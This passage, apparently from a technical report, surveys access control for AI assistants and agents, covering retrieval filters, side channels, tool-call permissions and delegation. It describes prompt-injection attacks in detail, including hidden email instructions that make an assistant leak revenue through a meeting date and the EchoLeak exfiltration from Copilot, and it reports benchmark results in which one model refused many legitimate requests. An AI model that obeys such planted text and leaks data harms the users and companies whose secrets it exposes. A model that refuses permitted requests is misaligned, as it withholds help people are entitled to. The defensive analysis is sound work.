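$$\text{time}(Q, T_P) \approx \text{time}(Q, T) + \text{time}(P, Q(T))$$

If no row matches, the policy has nothing to check and the second term is close to zero. If a hidden row matches, the database applies the policy and then returns nothing. Bob sees an empty result either way, but the query takes slightly longer when a hidden row matches.

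Dar, Hershcovitch and Morrison had already used this to test whether a particular value was present. Guessing a revenue figure one value at a time would take far too long, so Espiritu and Cash used ranges. Bob could ask for rows where the project is X and the revenue is below $500 million, then halve the range according to the response time. If he knows that the revenue is a whole number of dollars below $1 billion, thirty queries are enough. Dar and colleagues timed each query ten times and kept the shortest time to reduce noise. At that rate, Bob would need about 300 timings, plus some for calibration. By combining conditions on several columns, Espiritu and Cash could reconstruct entire rows.

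The risk of a timing attack through an assistant depends on which queries it will run for Bob. An assistant that turns his requests into database queries may let him set ranges freely, while one that runs a single fixed search gives him much less control. The model's response time also varies, which probably hides small differences in the database's response time. But an attacker who takes over an application with direct access to the database faces neither obstacle. Arceo and Narsing leave timing attacks out of their threat model, so their result of zero leakage does not cover them.

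### Old copies, missing labels and permissions that are too broad

Most company documents are stored in systems that keep their own access lists, such as SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. A search index usually holds a copy of those lists. In the preview version of Azure AI Search's connection to SharePoint, the index copies a document's permissions when it first adds the document, and Microsoft says they apply as soon as they are synchronised. If Alice later removes Bob's access to the budget review, the index keeps the old list until the company synchronises it again. Microsoft also offers a remote option that searches SharePoint directly and follows its current permissions.

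Group memberships can go out of date in the same way. AWS's *Document-level access controls* explains that Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications, receives the user's email address with each query and looks up that user's groups in data it collected earlier. If Bob leaves the finance group on Monday and the next collection runs on Tuesday night, until then he can still search finance documents that he can no longer open in SharePoint.

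Some permissions never reach the index. Microsoft warns that its search supports up to 1,000 permission entries for each SharePoint file and may not enforce any beyond that limit. It also says that certain processing features leave permissions out of the indexed content when documents come from its Azure data storage.

A system can handle a passage with no label by hiding it from everyone (failing closed) or showing it to everyone (failing open). Users notice and complain only when passages are hidden. In the survey's own experiments, Liu and colleagues removed 12.5% of the labels from a system that failed open. A filter that had blocked restricted documents when the labels were complete then allowed word-for-word copying at rates of 9.4% to 12.5%.

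A model can fill the gaps by working out who should see what, but it makes mistakes. ARBITER, a system described in the survey, uses AI to decide what a person's role allows. It scored 0.89 on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong refusals and wrong approvals, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. Another filter, which Byun and colleagues built to recognise confidential requests, caught 99% of them in ordinary tests but only 74% when the requests did not name the project. A company can avoid such guesses by labelling its documents properly.

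A label can also accurately copy a permission that was set by mistake. Suppose someone in human resources accidentally shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company in 2019. Bob never came across it because it was in an obscure folder. Now he asks the assistant what people in his team earn, and the search finds the spreadsheet by its meaning. Every check works correctly, since Bob does have permission. No filter can fix this, so the company has to find and correct such access lists, ideally before it switches the assistant on. It could start by searching for pay, layoffs and legal disputes from an ordinary employee's account.

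The application's own access can also be too broad. In an account of building such a system, Microsoft (2026) describes the common mistake of granting an application the `Sites.Read.All` permission, which lets it read every SharePoint site in the organisation. Like Hardy's compiler, the application then has far more authority than any of its users, and one faulty filter is enough to show users documents they may not read. Restricting the application to the sites it has to index limits what such a fault can expose.

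### Following links between documents

Some systems store, alongside the passages, a graph that links related documents, people and projects. The application runs an ordinary search, then follows links from the results to gather related material. This helps with questions whose answer is spread over several files.

Following links between documents can also bypass the filter. Bob may read a supplier's contract, so the search correctly returns it. The contract mentions Project X, which links to the budget review, which he may not read. If the software checks permissions only during the first search, the second step adds the review to Bob's context. Thornton (2026) concludes in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* that two secure retrieval steps can form an insecure system unless the software checks authorisation again between them. Liu and colleagues report in their survey that Thornton's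 score for this risk fell from 0.95 to zero on three document collections with this defence in place.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the defence as a check at every step along the graph. This check depends on accurate labels, and Thornton's defences became vulnerable again when 5% to 10% of the labels were wrong. When a point in the graph combines several sources, only people who may read all of them should receive it. For example, if the description of Project X draws on both the contract and the budget review, it should go only to people who may read both. Liu applies the same rule to summaries of several notes.

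### What the index gives away

Bob can learn about hidden documents even when none of them reaches his context. The simplest clue is the number of results. A search might always fetch ten passages, after which the application drops the ones Bob may not read. If he asks about closing the Lisbon office and gets only two results, that suggests eight restricted passages matched his question. Filtering before the ten passages are chosen removes this clue, because all ten then come from documents Bob may read.

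Relevance scores reveal more. Text search engines such as Elasticsearch and OpenSearch give more weight to rare words, and they may measure a word's rarity across the whole collection, including documents the user cannot see. The score of Bob's own document for the word "merger" then depends partly on how many hidden documents contain that word. Earlier researchers had used this to test for whole words. Espiritu and Cash found a similar leak in queries that complete a partial word, which lets an attacker work out a hidden word letter by letter. With a 26-letter alphabet, finding a ten-letter word this way takes at most 260 tests, while trying every combination would take about 141 trillion. In some configurations, Espiritu and Cash could also detect short sequences and use them to recover approximate text.

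Separate indexes prevent this leak, because the restricted documents no longer affect the scores that Bob sees. Hiding the scores only partly helps, because the order of the results can still reveal some of the same information.

The embeddings also need protection, because a program called Vec2Text can turn many of them back into something close to the original passage. An attacker needs the stored embeddings to do this, so a stolen backup or an untrustworthy hosting company is a greater danger than Bob's chat window. The survey by Liu and colleagues cites an experiment in which Huanyi Ye and colleagues encrypted embeddings in a way that preserves the distances between them, so that searches still work. The overlap between the reconstructed and original text fell from 83 to 12 on the 100-point BLEU scale. This encryption doesn't stop a model from quoting the passage in its answer. A company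 that labels its passages carefully may still store their embeddings with a service that doesn't enforce any of those labels.

Deleting a document does not always delete its embedding. Indexes that search along stored links often mark an entry as deleted but keep it until someone rebuilds the index. In *Ghost Vectors*, another study that the survey covers, Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered some text from such entries, with an overlap score of 0.207 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the encryption keys reduced the score to zero. On clinical notes the attack scored only 0.009 even without protection, because the program worked poorly on medical language, so a low score there is weak evidence that the defence works. A company that removes the budget review from its search should therefore also rebuild the index and destroy old backups that still contain the review's embeddings.

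## Who may receive an answer built from the context

A search filter checks the permissions of the person who asked, so even a filter that works correctly can expose a secret to someone else who reads the answer. When Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply to Bob, the filter applies Alice's permissions, and the draft may include information that Bob isn't allowed to see.

### The reply to Bob

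Bhatt and colleagues describe an attack in which Bob sends Alice an email containing hidden text. The text leads her assistant to suggest a meeting on 7 May, and from the date Bob learns that Project X earned $7 million. Bob can't open Alice's mailbox or files, but he can influence what her assistant retrieves, because the assistant searches her files using both her request and his email.

Better detection of malicious text would not fully solve this, because the instruction may not look malicious. Alice's manager might ask for the same figure in the same words, and the assistant should then supply it. The two emails differ only in whether the sender has a right to the answer, which the assistant cannot determine from their text.

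A date chosen from 31 days can carry about 5 bits of information ($\log_2 31 \approx 4.95$). A revenue figure below $10 million, exact to the dollar, is one of ten million values and needs about 23 bits, so Bob would need five such exchanges to get it. For most purposes, though, the rounded figure is damaging enough.

### The participant rule

Bhatt and colleagues propose that the system check the permissions of everyone involved before the model reads anything. Let $R$ be all the people who will read the answer, including the one who asked, and $A(d)$ the people on the access list of document $d$. The document may enter the context only if

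$$R \subseteq A(d)$$

For Alice's reply, $R$ contains Alice and Bob, plus Carol if Bob copied her on his email. Bob is not on the budget review's list, so the revenue never enters the model's context and the model cannot encode it in a date. The rule also covers the choice of model. A fine-tuned model may help with the reply only if everyone in $R$ may read its training documents. If Bob works for another company, usually only a general-purpose public model qualifies.

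The one exception is when Alice reviews drafts before they go out. The system may then ask for her consent to use a document that Bob can't read. If the assistant sends mail without review, it must leave the document out.

The rule can block even Bob's legitimate requests. To suggest a free day, the assistant needs Alice's calendar, which Bob probably can't open. A company could use a small program that extracts only the free days and lets the assistant share those. Other background information is harder to separate this way. If Bob asks for a raise, a good reply may depend on the company's salary bands, even though it shouldn't mention them.

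The assistant loses more documents as the number of recipients grows. Suppose each recipient may read 60% of the documents that would help Alice, independently of the others. The assistant can then use 60% of those documents with one recipient, but only $0.6^5$, or about 8%, with five. Colleagues' permissions usually overlap, so the loss within a team should be smaller, but a single outsider can exclude nearly every document. Bhatt and colleagues do not measure how this affects the quality of the answers.

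The consent exception also assumes that the information is Alice's to share. That is reasonable for her calendar, but the budget review belongs to the company, which may let her read it and still forbid her to pass it on. The adviser in Saltzer and Schroeder's example is under the same restriction with the taxpayer's records. Security engineers use the term declassification for an authorised decision to release information to someone its label would exclude. Alice's click is a declassification only if the company has given her the authority to make that decision.

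### Checking the finished draft

An output filter cannot correctly allow or block the sentence "Project X earned $7 million" without checking who will receive it, because the finance director is allowed to see that figure and Bob is not.

Giving the filter Bob's permissions would fix that example but would not stop a leak through the date. The assistant might have proposed 7 May because Alice really is free that day, and that innocent draft would be identical to the leaking one. No filter that sees only the draft can tell them apart, because they differ only in how the model arrived at the date. Bhatt and colleagues argue that the attack would even get past CaMeL, a system that fixes the steps of a task before outside text can alter them.

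A model can give an acceptable answer even when its context contains a forbidden fact, so scoring answers may miss the exposure. In *Authorization Before Context*, Liu (2026) therefore counts forbidden facts in the exact text that the system sends to the model.

Human review has limits too. Alice would notice a sentence about revenue, but she has no reason to question a date. She could judge better if the assistant told her that the draft used the budget review and that Bob can't open that document. Ordinary software can produce this notice from the retrieval log and the access list, without interpreting the draft. But the notice protects the company only if Alice reads it, and she may stop reading such notices if one appears on every reply that used her calendar.

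### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, disclose a user's private data. They named the flaw EchoLeak. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that the user did not have to click on anything. The email contained hidden instructions, and Copilot followed them when it processed the user's mail, collecting sensitive information from internal files.

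Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May and had closed the flaw by the time it became public on 11 June. The company said no customers were affected. The public vulnerability record, as GCVE (2025) reproduces it, also lists no known exploitation. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, counting effects beyond Copilot itself and a small risk of altered data. The US National Vulnerability Database's own rating, which included neither, was 7.5.

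Goldman writes that Copilot had protections to limit users to their own files. These could not stop the attack, because Copilot was working for the victim, who was allowed to read the files. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), the public advisories leave out the details needed to establish why the model followed the hidden commands. Copilot may have failed to distinguish them from the user's requests, or it may have identified them and followed them anyway.

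The participant rule would have helped only if the system had counted the attacker as a participant. If it counted only the victim, the rule would have allowed every document the victim could open. A stricter rule could also count whoever wrote each text in the context as a participant. This would be in line with the advice that a model's privileges should drop to the level of whoever wrote the text it is processing. But then the assistant could never use a private file to answer a stranger's email, which is often what its owner wants.

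### Shared documents and group chats

Bhatt and colleagues extend the attack to a document that Alice and Bob write together. Bob hides an instruction in the text. When Alice asks the assistant to improve a paragraph, the assistant draws on files that only she may read and works a private detail into a plausible sentence. Bob sees the detail the next time he opens the document. In this case $R$ must include everyone who can read the document, even people who have never edited it.

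That group can grow after the check. If Alice's manager shares the document with a supplier next month, the supplier will read what the assistant wrote today. Some chat services also show new members older messages. To follow the participant rule, the software would have to record which sources it used for each generated passage and check their access lists again whenever someone adds a reader.

A simpler design would give the model all the information and rely on it to restrict what each user can learn. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on this task. Each model guarded a resource, such as a salary database, while simulated employees asked for information, some falsely claiming authority. One score, out of 100, measured whether the model withheld restricted information, and another measured whether it helped people who had permission.

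GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for usefulness, because it refused many legitimate requests. GLM-5.3 did well on both, scoring 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for usefulness. Protection often weakened as the conversation continued. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. A company that tests only single questions may therefore overestimate how well a model protects secrets in a long group chat.

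Small models can do far worse. In *MemArena* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants with memory, Qwen3-8B leaked information in 94% to 98% of the cases where it should have refused. Telling the model the requester's name and how close that person was to the owner made no consistent difference.

### Saved memory

Liu's rule for saved notes works like the participant rule, but instead of an access list it uses the list of people who were present when the assistant recorded the note. The table shows which notes Alice's assistant may use in different conversations.

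| Who is present | Note from a group chat with Bob and Carol | Note from a private chat with Carol | Public note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alice and Bob | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alice, Bob and Carol | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alice and someone the system can't identify | No | No | Yes |

Removing a person from a conversation never reduces what the assistant may recall, so Bob can ask privately about something he heard in the group. The assistant cannot repeat to the group something Carol said privately.

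Common alternatives work less well. Tagging each note with a single user doesn't show whether Bob heard it alone or with others. Keeping the notes from each conversation separate avoids leaks but misses too many notes that the people present are entitled to. In Liu's test, a system that did this found 74% of the relevant notes they were entitled to, compared with 97% under the audience rule.

The audience comes from the messaging service's list of participants, so the content of a message can't widen it. If Bob plants a false note in a chat with Alice, the note can't reach a conversation that includes Carol. It can still mislead Alice, because the rule protects confidentiality and does not check whether notes are true.

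When Alice gives the assistant permission to share a note more widely, Liu keeps each permission separate. Suppose the assistant recorded Project X's revenue when Alice was alone, and she later allows it to use the figure in conversations with Bob and in conversations with Carol. The assistant still may not mention the figure when all three are present, because even though Bob and Carol both have the right to know it, a joint conversation could show Bob that Alice had also told Carol. The permissions also do not cover summaries based on the note, since a summary might still exist after the permission ends.

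This caution blocks some harmless uses. If Bob and Carol each tell Alice privately that the launch is late, neither note may be used in a meeting of all three, even though all of them already know. Liu accepts this because allowing such uses would require software to decide whether two notes state the same fact, and a mistake could cause a leak.

Summaries that combine material meant for different audiences were harder to handle in Liu's first design. If the system could not trace each statement in a summary to a source, it withheld the summary from everyone except the owner. The later design tracks the sources, so it can set a separate audience for each summary. In a small comparison, this kept all eight summaries available, while suppressing every mixed summary left none available.

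### Caches and logs

An application may save answers and reuse one when somebody asks a similar question. If Alice asks what Project X earned and Bob asks the same thing an hour later, a cache that compares only the questions gives him Alice's answer without running the search filter. To prevent this, the application must either store the permissions of the underlying documents with each answer and check Bob against them, or keep a separate cache for each set of permissions, which means reusing fewer answers.

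Model providers also cache the internal results of processing the start of a prompt, so that later requests with the same opening run faster. If users share the cache, a fast response may show Bob that somebody recently sent the same opening, so he could test guesses about what Alice wrote even though caching doesn't insert her text into his answer. Liu excludes such side channels, which reveal information through effects like timing, from the guarantee for saved memory.

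Logs can bring together restricted text from every user. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers keep complete records by default, including prompts, outside information, the model's reasoning and its outputs, so that investigators can learn why an agent failed. The record of Alice's request would then contain the passage from the budget review. Even if the answer omitted the revenue, the model's reasoning might include it. An engineer who maintains the assistant could read the figure in the log without permission to open the review.

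*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests redacting the logs in incident reports and limiting how long developers keep the full versions. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Early deletion reduces exposure but may destroy the only evidence of a leak. A company could keep the complete logs for a few named investigators and give its engineers a version without the retrieved text.

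### Inference from permitted fragments

Bob can sometimes work out a restricted fact from documents he is allowed to read. Suppose the company has three projects and publishes its total revenue of $40 million. Bob may read the reports for two of the projects, which earned $33 million together. Every one of these documents passes the participant rule, but an assistant that summarises them for him can subtract and tell him that the third, Project X, earned $7 million.

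Bob could have done the sum himself, so it is debatable whether the assistant has disclosed anything. But the assistant can find the relevant files and combine them in seconds, even if Bob didn't know which ones to look for. Facts that were safe mainly because nobody had time to connect them lose that protection.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, studied what an attacker can infer by combining answers from several agents that each hold a different table. In their example, one agent matches customer numbers to names, another matches the numbers to purchases, and a third holds insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three learns that John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and infers that he is monitoring himself for a possible heart problem. None of the tables contains that information.

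The researchers built 119 artificial scenarios, some with a sensitive conclusion and some with a harmless one. They gave the attacker a correct plan of which agents to ask, so the results approximate the worst case. When the agents simply reasoned step by step before answering, two of the three models blocked only 31% and 39% of sensitive queries.

Asking each agent to consider what the questioner might already know and want raised the blocking rate to 89–97%. But attempts to reach a harmless conclusion succeeded only 53–62% of the time, compared with 65–76% under lighter defences. In another defence, the agents shared their histories and voted on each query, with a single objection enough to block it. This stopped 86–90% of sensitive queries, and harmless ones succeeded 66–70% of the time.

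Patil and colleagues let the agents see one another's questions and answers, so the insurance agent may receive purchase records that its users have no right to see. The stronger defences also started with a description of what counted as sensitive, which a company would have to write for its own data. People who pool their answers outside the system could still defeat a defence that watches each person's questions separately.

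*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, finds that only information-flow control addresses both leaks through combination and inferences across sessions. This method attaches labels to data and restricts where the data may go. The labels can record that an answer drew on the company total and two project reports. Under the usual way of combining labels, Bob may still receive the answer because he may read all three sources. To prevent this, someone has to notice that the three sources together reveal Project X's revenue and give the combination a stricter label than any of them has alone.

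## What a tool call is allowed to do

A system has to grant permission to read information separately from permission to act. Permission to read Project X's revenue doesn't entitle Alice to pay an invoice from the project's budget. A payroll clerk may release a batch of salary payments without being allowed to open the salary file behind them.

Actions also need more exact permissions than facts do. If Alice reads the revenue figure twice, she learns nothing new the second time, but paying an invoice twice costs the company double. An action's effects also depend on who receives the email, how large the payment is and whether the call runs today or next week.

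### The parts of a call

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to send the quarterly report on Project X to Dana, the company's outside auditor. The model produces a call such as

`send_email(to="dana@auditor.example", attachment="project-x-q3.pdf")`

Surapani and colleagues break a tool call down into the chain of principals behind it, its operation, target, arguments, delegated scope and timing, and the evidence of where the request came from. The table breaks down Alice's request in a similar way.

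| Part of the call | In Alice's request | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Who asked** | Alice, through her assistant | The request really came from a stranger's email |
| **Whose credentials** | Alice's, or the assistant's own | The assistant's account can do more than Alice can |
| **Operation** | Send an email | Alice wanted only a draft |
| **Arguments** | Dana's address and the file name | The address belongs to another Dana |
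| **Resource** | The report, and the mailbox that sends it | The file name now leads to a different version |
| **Lasting effect** | Dana has a copy that Alice can't take back | A retry sends the report twice |

Surapani and colleagues divide the chain of principals into the user, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts and the tool. The organisation can forbid a call that Alice really wants, for example by banning attachments to outside addresses.

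Apart from any change it makes, a tool call moves information in two directions. The arguments go out to whoever runs the tool, as the revenue figure does in a public web search, and the result comes back into the model's context. Even a failed call can return something sensitive. For example, an attempt to delete a customer record may return "no such customer", which reveals that the person is not a customer. Every result therefore needs the same checks as a retrieved document.

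### Whose credentials the tool receives

Most tools require a credential, such as a password or a cryptographic token, before they act. In the simplest design, the assistant uses one service account for everybody. The finance system then can't distinguish Alice's calls from Bob's, so the assistant's developers have to rebuild the separate permissions in their own code, and a mistake there turns the assistant into a confused deputy. The finance system's log also becomes less useful, since it lists every change under the assistant's account.

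With delegated credentials, the assistant instead presents a token tied to the person it is working for. If Bob asks for the revenue, the finance system refuses the call because the token is Bob's, no matter what led the model to make it. The system that holds the data and the current rules makes the check.

This arrangement protects Alice's colleagues better than it protects Alice. If her token carries her full authority, a single injected instruction in her mailbox can use everything she can reach. A safer token covers only the overlap of three sets of permissions:

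$$P_{\text{call}} \subseteq P_{\text{Alice}} \cap P_{\text{company}} \cap P_{\text{task}}$$

Here $P_{\text{Alice}}$ is what Alice may do herself, $P_{\text{company}}$ is what the company allows agents to do, and $P_{\text{task}}$ is what she has delegated for this task. A service account is still reasonable for work with no user behind it, such as a nightly backup, as long as it has only the permissions the job needs.

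The usual way to issue delegated credentials is OAuth, a standard for giving an application limited access to an account. Alice's browser opens a page run by an authorization server, a service that the finance system trusts to identify users. She logs in there, so the assistant never receives her password. The page lists the permissions the assistant is requesting, which are called scopes and written as short strings such as `files:read`. If she agrees, the server issues an access token, which the assistant sends with each later request.

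### Scopes in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Developers download its software development kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The current version is dated 28 July 2026, and the project's roadmap lists the next for 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

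Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the specification's section on permissions, builds on OAuth. Support for it is optional, and it covers only tools that the agent reaches over HTTP. A tool server that runs on Alice's own computer and exchanges text directly with the agent should take its credentials from its local environment instead.

When an agent calls a protected server without a token, the server rejects the request and can specify the scope it requires. The agent's software then sends Alice to the login page, gets a token and repeats the request. Every server must check that the token was issued for it, and may not accept or pass on any other token. A malicious calendar tool that Alice has connected therefore can't use her calendar token to access the finance system.

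An agent may discover halfway through a task that it needs more. If it has `files:read` and tries to save a file, the server can refuse and ask for `files:write`. The agent's software should then request the new scope together with all the scopes it requested before:

$$S_{\text{next}} = S_{\text{before}} \cup S_{\text{needed}}$$

Without this rule, an agent that gains the right to write might lose the right to read. The drawback is that permissions accumulate. An agent that needed to save one file at ten o'clock may still be able to change files at noon, unless the token expires or the software requests fewer permissions.

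The specification also advises software to request only the scopes that its operations need, but even the narrowest suitable scope may be far too broad. A scope such as `mail:send` permits any email. If Alice has 500 contacts and 2,000 files, it allows a million combinations of one recipient and one attachment, when she wanted only one. A server may use a call's arguments to determine which scopes to require, so it could demand an extra scope for addresses outside the company, but that would only separate internal emails from external ones. To permit only the email that sends this report to Dana, the server would have to create a scope for that recipient and attachment and send Alice back to the login page to approve it.

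### Rules on arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a separate check between the agent and its tools, with rules that cover arguments as well as tool names. In simplified notation, a rule for Alice's request would be

`allow send_email when to == "dana@auditor.example" and attachment == "project-x-q3.pdf"`

A policy is a list of such rules. When the model proposes a call, ordinary code finds the rules for that tool and applies the ones that forbid calls before the ones that allow them. If no rule matches, the code blocks the call and normally returns an error, so the agent can continue with the rest of the task. Rules can also use comparisons and text patterns, for example to allow payments up to $100 or emails to any address at one company.

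Nobody could write a new policy by hand for every request, so a language model drafts it from the user's instructions and the list of tools. In the main example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that has arrived by email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model therefore proposes adding tools to read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to

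`allow send_slack_msg when to == "alice"`

One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The policy has no rule that allows `send_email`, so the code blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

The to-do list and the attack both reached the agent through email, and both called for tools that the policy didn't yet allow. A model that updates the policy after reading such messages could be fooled into adding the attacker's tool. Shi and colleagues therefore let it reduce permissions freely but not add to them. Let $A(P)$ be the set of all calls that policy $P$ allows. A new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

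$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind exactly, checks whether the updated policy allows any call that the old one didn't. If it does, the update needs approval, so between approvals the set of allowed calls can shrink but not grow. Replacing Dana with another recipient needs approval even though the policy still allows just one address, because the old policy didn't allow calls to the new address.

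The system reduced the success rate of injections from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, both ran the agent and wrote the policies. The rate also fell for agents with more resistant models, from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.

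These low rates came from the quality of the policies that the model wrote, so they are weak evidence for the guarantee. To imitate a careless user, the researchers had the system approve every expansion automatically, which meant the solver's test stopped nothing. Other settings on AgentDojo are more informative. The first policy alone, with no updates, brought the rate down to 2.5%. Denying every expansion gave the lowest rate of any automatic setting, and having a person review the first policy and each expansion brought the rate to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so this person had few decisions to make.

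A tool call can satisfy a rule on its arguments and still do harm. The Slack rule fixes the recipient but allows any text, which is harmless when the recipient is the user. If Alice's policy let the assistant send Dana any text, the policy would not stop it from including another project's revenue. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that work entirely through permitted choices, such as a product page that leads a shopping agent to choose the attacker's goods.

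### Passing authority on

An agent often divides a task among sub-agents. Alice's assistant might start one to find the report and another to write the email. If both receive a copy of the assistant's token, the one that finds the report can also send email.

Among the remedies that Zhou and Zhang survey are Macaroons, tokens that anyone holding them can restrict further without contacting the server. The server has a secret key $k$ and signs a token with identifier $id$ by computing

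$$s_0 = \text{HMAC}(k, id)$$

HMAC is a standard function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. To add a restriction $c_1$, such as "read only", the assistant computes

$$s_1 = \text{HMAC}(s_0, c_1)$$

The agent gives the sub-agent $id$, $c_1$ and $s_1$ but keeps $s_0$. The sub-agent can add another restriction, such as "only the Project X folder", in the same way. To remove "read only", it would need $s_0$, which it can't work out from $s_1$. The server knows $k$, so it can recompute the whole chain and check every restriction in it.

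The signatures prevent a token from gaining permissions, but they don't show whether its original restrictions were right. In some of the systems in the survey, software chooses the scopes by comparing their meaning with the task description, and a token is just as hard to forge when the software chooses badly.

MCP does not yet have a standard way to do this. Its roadmap says that authorization assumes a person with a browser is present to give consent, while more and more requests come from agents whose user is absent or from sub-agents that should have less authority than their parent. Many existing servers rely on pasted-in access keys or long-lived tokens. The maintainers plan to work on delegation, but the roadmap makes no firm commitment.

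Permissions can also be limited in time. MiniScope, another system in the survey, handles an agent's requests through an intermediary that keeps the reusable credentials and grants permissions for one session, so an attacker who makes the agent reveal its entire context finds no password there. The July version of MCP removed the protocol's own sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to keep data between calls now issues a handle, a reference that the agent sends back as an ordinary argument. Developers who want a permission to end with the task have to store it in the record the handle refers to or use a short-lived token. Because the model fills in the handle, the server should also check that the handle belongs to the user whose token came with the call.

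A system that keeps a record of the session can limit the combined effect of calls. A rule that only caps each payment at $100 allows fifty payments of $99, or $4,950 in total. Bounded Agents, also in the survey, tracks each session's history and budget and rejects combinations of calls that its rules prohibit. Surapani and colleagues consider limits on the combined effect of many calls one of the main unsolved problems in the field.

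Withdrawing authority is complicated when people share an agent. Suppose Alice and the finance director have both authorised a reporting agent, and Alice then withdraws her authorisation. In a system called VERA, the agent keeps its access as long as any valid chain of delegation remains, so the director's grant stays in force. The company would still have to make sure that the agent stops working for Alice.

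### Approval and its timing

If Alice clicks yes on a prompt that reads "Allow sending email?", her approval is as broad as a scope. SUDP, a design in the same survey, ties her approval to a standard description of one operation. A separate program holds the credentials and carries out the operation only if it matches what she approved, so the agent can't show her the report and then send something else.

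The description has to identify the file's contents as well as its name, because someone may save a new version of `project-x-q3.pdf` after Alice clicks. A related system, ZTAC, finds the object a name refers to before deciding whether to allow an operation, then checks that the operation reaches the same object when it runs.

Other facts can change while an approved action waits. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Closure Graph*, keep a record of what each approval depends on. Suppose a user asks an agent to book flights for two passengers, A and B, with a limit of $100 on B's fare. The agent finds B a fare of $80. The system treats the payment $v$ as authorised if

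$$\text{auth}(v) = \text{avail}(v) \cdot b(v) \cdot \text{auth}(\ell) = 1$$

Each term is 0 or 1. $\text{avail}(v)$ is 1 if the payment reflects the current fare, $b(v)$ is 1 if the fare is within the limit, and $\text{auth}(\ell)$ is 1 if the user's permission for the limit $\ell$ is still in effect. If the fare rises to $120, the old payment is out of date and $\text{avail}(v)$ becomes 0. Recalculating the payment returns $\text{avail}(v)$ to 1, but $b(v)$ is now 0. The system asks the user to raise B's limit and leaves A's booking alone. A simpler system might block the call without asking for what is missing, or make the user approve the entire trip again.

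Some consequences need their own approval even when the user has authorised the action that causes them. Paying a $348 fare with a $500 non-refundable certificate loses $152, so the system shows the user that loss and waits for a decision. It also blocks anything that breaks the airline's rules, which the user cannot waive.

Wang and colleagues tested three models on airline and retail tasks and found that agents acted more safely with this protection than with existing guards, while still completing tasks well. The protection depends on developers listing the facts that matter to each action. If nobody lists the departure airport, an approval stays valid even when the airport changes. The fare could also change between the last check and the booking. The airline can guard against this by accepting a maximum price with the call and enforcing it. Zhou and Zhang also point out the risk of retries.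 If the confirmation of a booking gets lost, the agent can't tell whether the booking succeeded, and trying again may buy a second ticket with an approval meant for one.

Exact approvals protect Alice only if she reads them. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) cites figures published by Anthropic showing that people accept most permission prompts. They may be right to, since most requests may well be harmless, but someone who has just approved fifty harmless requests is more likely to miss a harmful one. Developers can reduce this fatigue by asking for approval only when permissions expand, as in Progent, or by having a second model review requests, though a second model makes the check depend on a model's judgement again.

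### Enabled and intended authority

An agent's permissions nearly always allow more than its user intended. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal permissions as a set $T_q$ of only the actions needed to fulfil request $q$. Any action outside $T_q$ counts as privilege escalation, even if the agent's credentials permit it. In practice, nobody has a complete list of these actions before the work begins, so every policy only approximates $T_q$.

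Chen and colleagues measured how much authority three coding agents have: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a credentials file. For each of 13 configurations, they worked out which outcomes were possible and the smallest group of participants that could bring each one about. The participants were the assistant, the user and, in some configurations, a second model that reviewed requests. The table gives the results for seven configurations.

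| Configuration | Possible outcomes, of 599 | Outcomes the assistant can bring about alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Codex, asks the user for approval | 597 | 318 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 79 |
| Gemini CLI, Auto-edit | 552 | 170 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 545 |

A mode's name is a poor guide to what it permits. Codex's Full Access mode makes only two more outcomes possible, but it allows 279 others without the user's approval. OpenCode's Plan mode blocks the built-in file editor, yet every outcome remains possible because the assistant can still edit files from the command line. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes access to the command line, leaving only 76 outcomes possible.

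Sub-agents often had as much authority as the agent that started them. OpenCode's Explore sub-agent, whose job is to look through code, could bring about all 537 outcomes by itself.

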